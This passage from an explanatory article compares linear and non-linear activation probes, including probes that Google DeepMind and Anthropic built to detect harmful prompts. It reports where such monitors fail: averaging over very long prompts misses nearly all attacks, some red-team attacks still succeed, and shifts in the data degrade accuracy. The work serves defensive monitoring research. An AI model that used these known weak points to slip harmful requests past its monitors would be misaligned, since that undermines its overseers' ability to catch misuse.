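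The gain over a linear probe also varies by kind of harm. At layer 40 of Gemma, the degree-5 polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes and discrimination. This may be because such harms depend on how parts of a prompt combine. Asking for a shop's address is usually fine, but asking for a private person's may not be. However, each category contains only a fraction of the 1,700 test prompts, and picking out the categories with the largest gains exaggerates the effect.

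If combinations of coordinates matter, they are not easy to identify. Oldfield and colleagues broke down the degree-2 score of a prompt asking for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. The pairs of coordinates that contributed most each added only about 0.005 to a total of 18.11. With one direction per degree instead of 64, the polynomial did not reliably beat the linear probe.

### When the problem is the token or the pooling

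A probe can only recover information that is present at the token it is applied to. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examined the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, at the token that marks the end of the caption. At the last layer, a linear probe for the spatial relation in the caption scored 0.066 on the paper's scale, and a neural probe scored 0.086. A linear probe given only a list of the caption's words scored 0.359. The model probably fails to carry the relation to that token, in which case no probe there could recover it.

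The neural probe did better in early layers, reaching 0.214. But the same kind of probe scored 0.218 on the word list, so the neural probe was probably computing the relation from the words.

Averaging scores across tokens causes a different problem, because many harmless tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, and a probe gives the 100 harmful ones a score of 10 each and the rest −1. The average is −0.99, so the probe classifies the prompt as harmless even though it scored every harmful token correctly. Using the highest score instead solves this but causes false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many tokens that the probe could wrongly score as harmful.

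Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column of the table is an average over nine test sets, with false alarms on ordinary prompts weighted ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
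| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |

The first two probes have the same linear form and training method, and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. Changing how the scores are combined reduced the share of missed attacks from 99% to 2%, so curved geometry did not cause the first probe's failure on long attacks.

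The attention probes pass each token's activation through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. The last probe in the table, which the researchers selected for further experiments, takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It has less than half the weighted error of the averaging linear probe, but the two differ in token weighting and windows as well as in the neural network, so we can't credit the improvement to non-linearity alone.

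### Improving a linear probe without bending it

Anthropic's published work on its deployed monitors focuses on improving linear probes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared it mainly with separate language models fine-tuned for the same task, so their results don't show what a curved boundary would add, though they do show how much depends on other choices.

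The probe took the activations of all layers as a single long list, and using fewer layers consistently made it worse. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded in a test on roughly 7,000 exchanges written by people trying to break the safeguards. Such a probe is still linear, but it can use a concept that is linearly decodable at only some layers, as "country" was in BlueDot's network.

Another choice was the training loss. The label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for scoring that early part as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues averaged scores over 16 tokens and gave more weight in the loss to positions where that average was high. Each change helped, and using both worked best. The resulting probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 with a tiny fraction of the compute,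 although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### When the problem is a shift in the data

The attention probe in the Gemini experiment missed 88% of long attacks when it was trained only on short prompts, and 1% when it was trained on long ones too. The probe had the same form in both cases, so the difference came from the training data. Adding long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so the researchers looked for probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

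Truth and negation provide an example with simple geometry. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler studied it in *Truth is Universal* (2024). A probe trained to separate true from false affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", can fail on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in France". Leaving out a constant, they modelled the activations as

x = t·g + t·p·h,

where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and g and h are fixed directions. Truth therefore moves an activation along g + h in affirmative statements and along g − h in negated ones.

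A probe trained only on affirmative statements may score false negated statements above true ones, as in the earlier XOR example with "banana". But a linear probe trained on both kinds can use the part of g perpendicular to h, where the score depends only on truth. A flat boundary can therefore separate true statements from false ones, even though the direction for "true" shifts with negation.

A related weakness is that a linear probe could learn to predict latitude by recognising the country and adding the right number for it, even if the model stored no map. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 50%. In the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% for places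 in countries left out of training. The probes generally put those places in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely changed the error (11.5% against 11.9%).

Richer probes sometimes perform better than linear ones when the data shifts. Oldfield and colleagues tested their Gemma probes on ToxicChat, a set of about 5,000 user prompts with different rules for what counts as toxic. The linear probe's F1 score was 46.3 and the polynomial probe's was 57.7. A different threshold doesn't explain the gap, because the polynomial probe caught more of the toxic prompts (82% against 79%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the others (8% against 13%).

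A researcher can tell the possible causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If a new linear probe trained on the new kind of input works, the shift was the problem. If a linear probe works at another token or with another pooling method, the original choice was the problem. If both of these fail but a non-linear probe succeeds on the same activations with the same training data, curved geometry becomes a likely cause. Even then, the non-linear probe may be doing part of the computation itself, as in the viewpoint task.

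### Which concepts get tested

The small gaps in these studies may partly reflect which concepts researchers choose. Concepts that a linear probe reads well are natural subjects for papers, and when a probe can't read a concept, researchers may conclude that the model lacks it. Researchers also need labels, which favours concepts with obvious words for them. For example, *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models represent six scientific topics in linearly separable ways. Texts on different sciences use different vocabularies, so this is close to the easiest case for a linear probe.

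Some studies have the opposite selection bias, because researchers who propose a non-linear probe have a reason to look for concepts that need one, as Lee and Kondor did with XOR. The comparisons on harmful prompts are probably less affected by either bias, because researchers chose that concept for safety reasons.

None of this work can estimate how many concepts were left out because nobody thought to label them. Researchers have no list of all the features a language model represents. The BlueDot entrants knew that their network represented eight features because it had eight outputs, so when a probe failed for one of them, they knew to examine that feature more closely.
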